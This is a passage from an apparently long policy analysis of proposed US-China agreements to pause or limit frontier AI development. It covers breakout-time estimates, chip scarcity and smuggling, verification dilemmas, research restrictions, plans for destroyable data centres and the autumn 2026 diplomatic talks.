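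| Destroying the data centres | days | sites within reach and a willingness to use force | hidden chips, copied weights |
| Restarting one's own programme | weeks to months | staff and chips kept ready | the violator's programme |
| Sanctions | at least six months | other countries' cooperation | the programme, unless its leaders change their minds |

Finke describes proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but takes a more pessimistic case as the baseline. In that case the parties cannot halt each other, and the main reason to comply is that cheating would damage a country's reputation. The threat of that damage is a reason not to start a prohibited training run, but it would not stop one that finishes in six weeks.

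The threat to restart is credible only if restarting leaves the cheated country better off than not restarting. In Gan's main example, restarting recovers 1.2 units of value for that country, which is a 60% chance of surviving the race times half of a prize worth 4. The extra spending and danger take away 0.8, leaving a small net gain of 0.4.

Agreeing on responses in advance would save most of the time spent deciding. In the earlier example, 500,000 chips need 46 days to reach a dangerous level, so the Iran deal's slowest procedure, at 103 days, would end eight weeks too late. If the treaty instead counted a loss of monitoring at a large site as a violation in itself and listed the permitted responses, the process could be much shorter. Noticing the loss might take one day, waiting for an explanation five (the draft treaty's deadline), choosing a response three and switching off the chips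 one. That is ten days in total, which leaves 36 to spare. Daley also wants consequences agreed beforehand and graduated, for instance tighter inspection first and then suspended market access. Those steps would suit a violation such as late paperwork, but a 46-day breakout would need one of the more severe responses on the list.

Acting within the first few hours raises the risk of responding to a false alarm, since a cut cable looks much like an expulsion of inspectors at that stage. This favours switching chips off over bombing data centres, because a government can turn the chips back on if it was wrong.

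The best objection to this premise is historical. Governments watched Iran's breakout time fall for years without agreeing on a response. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, add the example of the Treaty of Versailles, whose parties knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing effective to stop it. A longer breakout time would not have helped in either case. The reply is that acting against Iran meant persuading reluctant partners or going to war, whereas a government that held a key to its rival's chips could act easily, reversibly and alone. The premise is therefore plausible for declared chips with locks of this kind, which engineers have yet to perfect, but doubtful for the tools that governments have used so far.

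### Whether chips are scarce and countable

The case is strongest for new chips. *AI breakout time*, the September proposal for capability breakout, notes that ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, depends on one German company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would use this concentration by having the two governments tell the few chip companies to sell only to licensed customers. Both governments would audit the sales.

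The chips already in use are a weaker point, because smugglers have evaded export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American rules by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power and more than the 500,000 that Plan A's scenario gives to a secret Chinese project.

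Supporters can reply that the smugglers were evading a ban the Chinese government had no wish to enforce. If China signed an agreement, it would have to declare those chips, most of which are probably in ordinary data centres. This partly answers the objection, but the estimate's range is too wide to check a declaration against. If China declared 600,000 smuggled chips, American inspectors could not tell from these figures whether it had declared all of them or was keeping another million.

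The key supplies may also become less scarce. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of them has a half-life of five to ten years. That is long enough for a short agreement, but one meant to last for decades would have to stop new suppliers from emerging. This is why Scher and colleagues would control exports of chip-making equipment as well as chips.

### Whether monitors can find and watch the chips

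The two countries could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips because most AI chips sit in enormous data centres, and inspectors could trace the rest through the records of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Some of the data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because the evidence that reassures one side also reveals information about the other. Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiations on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than scientific findings, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

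Daley expects these difficulties to make one another worse in the case of AI. To show that a training run stayed below a limit, an operator may have to reveal how many chips it has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. A rival could use this to work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work, and better AI would let it infer more from the same records years later. The inspected country therefore hands over less, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which makes the inspected country even more nervous. Improving the monitors' technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

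Daley proposes building systems that reveal only whether the operator complied, and testing them jointly before treaty positions become fixed. Scientists did something similar for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Daley claims only that such measures would slow the cycle.

The cycle should be weaker where the chips are used less. An inspector who confirms that a hall of chips is switched off learns very little about its owner's work. The most intrusive checks are needed when chips keep running commercial and military tasks, so a smaller or idler stock is also easier to verify.

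As the world's stock of chips grows, the monitors' task gets harder even if they do not get any worse at it. A secret project with 500,000 chips would be about 1.25% of a world stock of 40 million, roughly the number at the end of 2026, but only 0.25% of the 200 million that Plan A assumes for 2029. To rule out such a project, monitors would have to account for just under 99% of all chips in 2026 and more than 99.75% three years later.

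### Whether what leaks is slow to use

By the AI Futures Project's figures, a secret project short of chips might need a decade to do what the leaders could do in a year. Each method the project can copy narrows that gap. One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much would leak under three levels of secrecy. The estimates assume that half of progress comes from better methods and data, and half from training compute, whose benefit a thief gets by stealing the model weights.

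| Level of secrecy | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress leaked | Safety information still public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all training code | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release a filtered account | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

In the first row, half of 67% plus half of 10% gives 38%. (The author labels the first column of figures as the share defended, but the totals are correct only if it is the share that leaks.) These figures are one person's guesses, but they illustrate the tradeoff. Plan A accepts the larger leak, 38%. Cutting it to 7% would also stop outside researchers and the public from judging whether the permitted models were safe.

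A far more efficient AI method would make counting chips pointless. The reader of Plan A who expects such a method would restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, punish those who passed it on, and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader asked what would happen next, since both governments would then know the method and each could use it without the other finding out. The first reader conceded that this would still be very bad news and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay.

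The evidence on how researchers find new methods is mixed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports on a study of the innovations behind two published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations help much more at one scale than at another. A secret group could therefore come up with ideas on hardware nobody would notice, but would need far more chips to learn which of them work at large scale. This makes a slow accumulation of secret methods manageable, though a single large jump is still possible.

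AI that could do the research would weaken the premise further. Scher notes that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but would then need only chips. It would also have fewer employees who might report it.

### What negotiators could change

Negotiators could lengthen breakout time by capping or shrinking the stock of chips. Halving the number of chips doubles the time a training run takes, and by the AI Futures Project's rule a tenfold cut would make research about five times slower. If the stock merely stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stay at twelve months. Halving a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would remove chips worth about $600 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. That figure is probably too high, since newer chips give more computing power per dollar, but it leaves out the value of the lost services.

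Destroying the weights of the strongest models would set back followers as well as leaders, because Chinese companies have depended heavily on distilling American models, according to *AI breakout time*. It would not set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, and safety researchers would lose the best models to study. Locking the weights in a jointly guarded store would avoid some of the loss to safety research, but the models would then resemble the centrifuges that Iran kept under seal. A violator's breakout time would be the time needed to break in plus the time needed to advance from the locked models.

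Methods improve threefold each year, which shortens breakout time faster than anything else analysts have measured. Restricting research addresses this improvement. Scher lists 28 ways of checking such a ban. Eight would help find secret projects, and twelve would apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as former AI developers. Five would examine what declared chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

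Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. An American scheme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher prefers to monitor declared organisations with software that reads their code and flags forbidden work, so that human inspectors see little beyond what it flags. Reviewing every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods would be especially useful, since a group that had made a secret discovery could not then exploit it on the large clusters.

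Much of the slowdown in AI research would come from criminal penalties. Scher guesses that effort on leading-edge AI research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its former level. If methods improved in proportion to effort, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of between 1 and 12%. This estimate is optimistic if AI systems do the research, because criminal penalties would not deter them.

These measures would burden people more than budgets. They include search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers, and Scher warns that governments could use some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Existing treaties may also be misleading precedents, because some of their powers have never been used. The chemical weapons treaty lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever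 done so.

*AI breakout time* would tighten the limits after a leak, but this protects only against improvements that the authority running the pause knows about, and a violator would not disclose its own. Tightening the limits also creates a bad incentive. If the authority ordered the destruction of the strongest permitted model whenever an efficient method leaked, a country without that model would lose nothing by leaking such a method.

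Plan A, by contrast, calls for building many more chips, monitoring them, and putting them where they would be easy to destroy. Monitors can guard chips in ways they cannot guard ideas, and plentiful computing power would let developers use safer methods even when those methods were less efficient. But if the agreement collapsed, far more chips would be available for a race.

Under the deal, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China would put its own in Canada. American forces could not hold a site in Mongolia against China, but they could wreck it as they left, and the same would be true of Chinese forces in Canada. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, each side could also hold kill switches for the other's chips. Once the new chips were destroyed or disabled, both countries would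 fall back on a smaller stock agreed beforehand, in proportion to what each had before the deal. One of the authors argues that sites further from the rival would be worse, because the two countries might fight over them, one might keep its own, or neither might bother to destroy anything.

The prospect of losing its own new chips as well should discourage either side from striking first. But by then both economies would depend on those data centres, and a government would be reluctant to destroy them over ambiguous evidence. The scheme also covers only what the two countries had built since the deal. If the fallback stock were close to the 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of the scenario, it would still be enough for an open breakout within days.

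### How long each plan is meant to last

The proposals give very different lengths of time, partly because some describe how long an agreement should last and others describe how much warning it should provide.

| Proposal | Length of the restraint | Breakout time | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | potentially decades | no single figure | low training limits and bans on research |
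| Plan A | about ten years, until 2040 | over ten years for a secret project, days or weeks for an open one | open research, and chips that can be destroyed |
| *AI breakout time* | no end date | two to three years, and at least one | limits on models and chips, lowered when necessary |
| Gan's main example | 36 months proposed, 18.9 worth keeping | 12 months, falling to 6.9 | monitoring and the threat to restart |

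Scher and colleagues want the halt to last decades because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they would wait until somebody does. They also think it has to be worldwide. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would probably catch up a couple of years into a joint pause with China. They list the drawbacks of a halt, including forgone benefits, the loss of the American lead, leaked secrets and some openings for authoritarian governments, and say the political will does not yet exist.

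*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons to doubt that any pause could last that long. A complete halt would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the risk from secret projects grows the longer the halt goes on. Its forecast for Plan A itself is hardly more optimistic, with about a 50% chance that the plan would break down or badly degrade within ten years. One author puts the chance that a secret project would overtake the deal's members, or come close enough to force them to act, at about 20%.

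If an agreement has even odds of surviving ten years and the risk stays the same each year, it has one chance in four of surviving twenty and one in eight of surviving thirty. Scher and colleagues could answer that conditions when the agreement fails matter too. A violator would have far more to do if it collapsed after twenty years of few chips and little research than if it collapsed after ten years of building.

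A shorter pause might be enough if people used it well. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A joint 12-month pause for safety research cuts that to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If the first country cannot do this, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, so almost all the benefit depends on that assumption. The Plan A author who made the leak estimates also cares more about what happens during the delay than about its length. That author estimates a 95% chance of a great future with a well-run ten-year version of the plan, 50% with ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown.

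### Those who doubt any deal

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that Plan A is candid about its chances, which its authors individually put at only 3 to 15%. But Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* considers nuclear arms control a good model for writing AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, and asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead.

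Dodge and Hochberg go further and expect China to sign a treaty in order to cheat. They argue that courts and companies in the United States would obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not, and that any general slowdown would help the country that was behind. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against such an adversary, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent as widely as it can, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

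Their point about general-purpose models is a strong argument against any agreement that tries to control how people use AI. It is weaker against a limit on training, which takes a great many chips running for weeks. The Iran negotiators chose breakout time because they didn't trust Iran, so the expectation of cheating isn't an argument against it. Their own evidence also weakens the case for their alternative, denying chips to China. They describe restricted chips being diverted through Singapore and rented by Chinese organisations through cloud services, and they concede that nobody polices these routes rigorously enough. Their alternative would require the United States to do much of the same counting and tracing, without China's help.

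Daley suggests a smaller bargain in which the two countries would accept no caps, but each would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. The only violation would be an undeclared run. Both could keep developing AI, and neither would have to mobilise in a panic over a rumour. The bargain would not lengthen the time needed to build a dangerous model, so it would help a government prepare, as the 1946 plan for atomic energy promised time to arm, but would not help it stop anyone. Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country in the lead that did expect this would have no reason to give its rival notice.

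### What governments have discussed

No government has publicly adopted a breakout target for AI, and none of the public accounts of the autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China mentions one. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who was to lead the American side, dismissed a halt, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A post by China's state broadcaster had set two conditions for talks: the Americans would have to separate real security threats from mere competition, and show that any rules bound their own companies first.

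The Center, a Washington think tank, proposed five modest results for the talks: an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine threat, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a commitment to publish safety research, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow development, but suggested no limit on chips or models and no minimum warning time.

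On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks did not cover export controls on chips, the subject most closely related to calculating breakout time. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

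President Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel could shorten the first stage of a response, because a government that saw something alarming could ask about it at once.

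Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next round had yet to take place. Bessent wanted a channel for each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but neither government had still said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.
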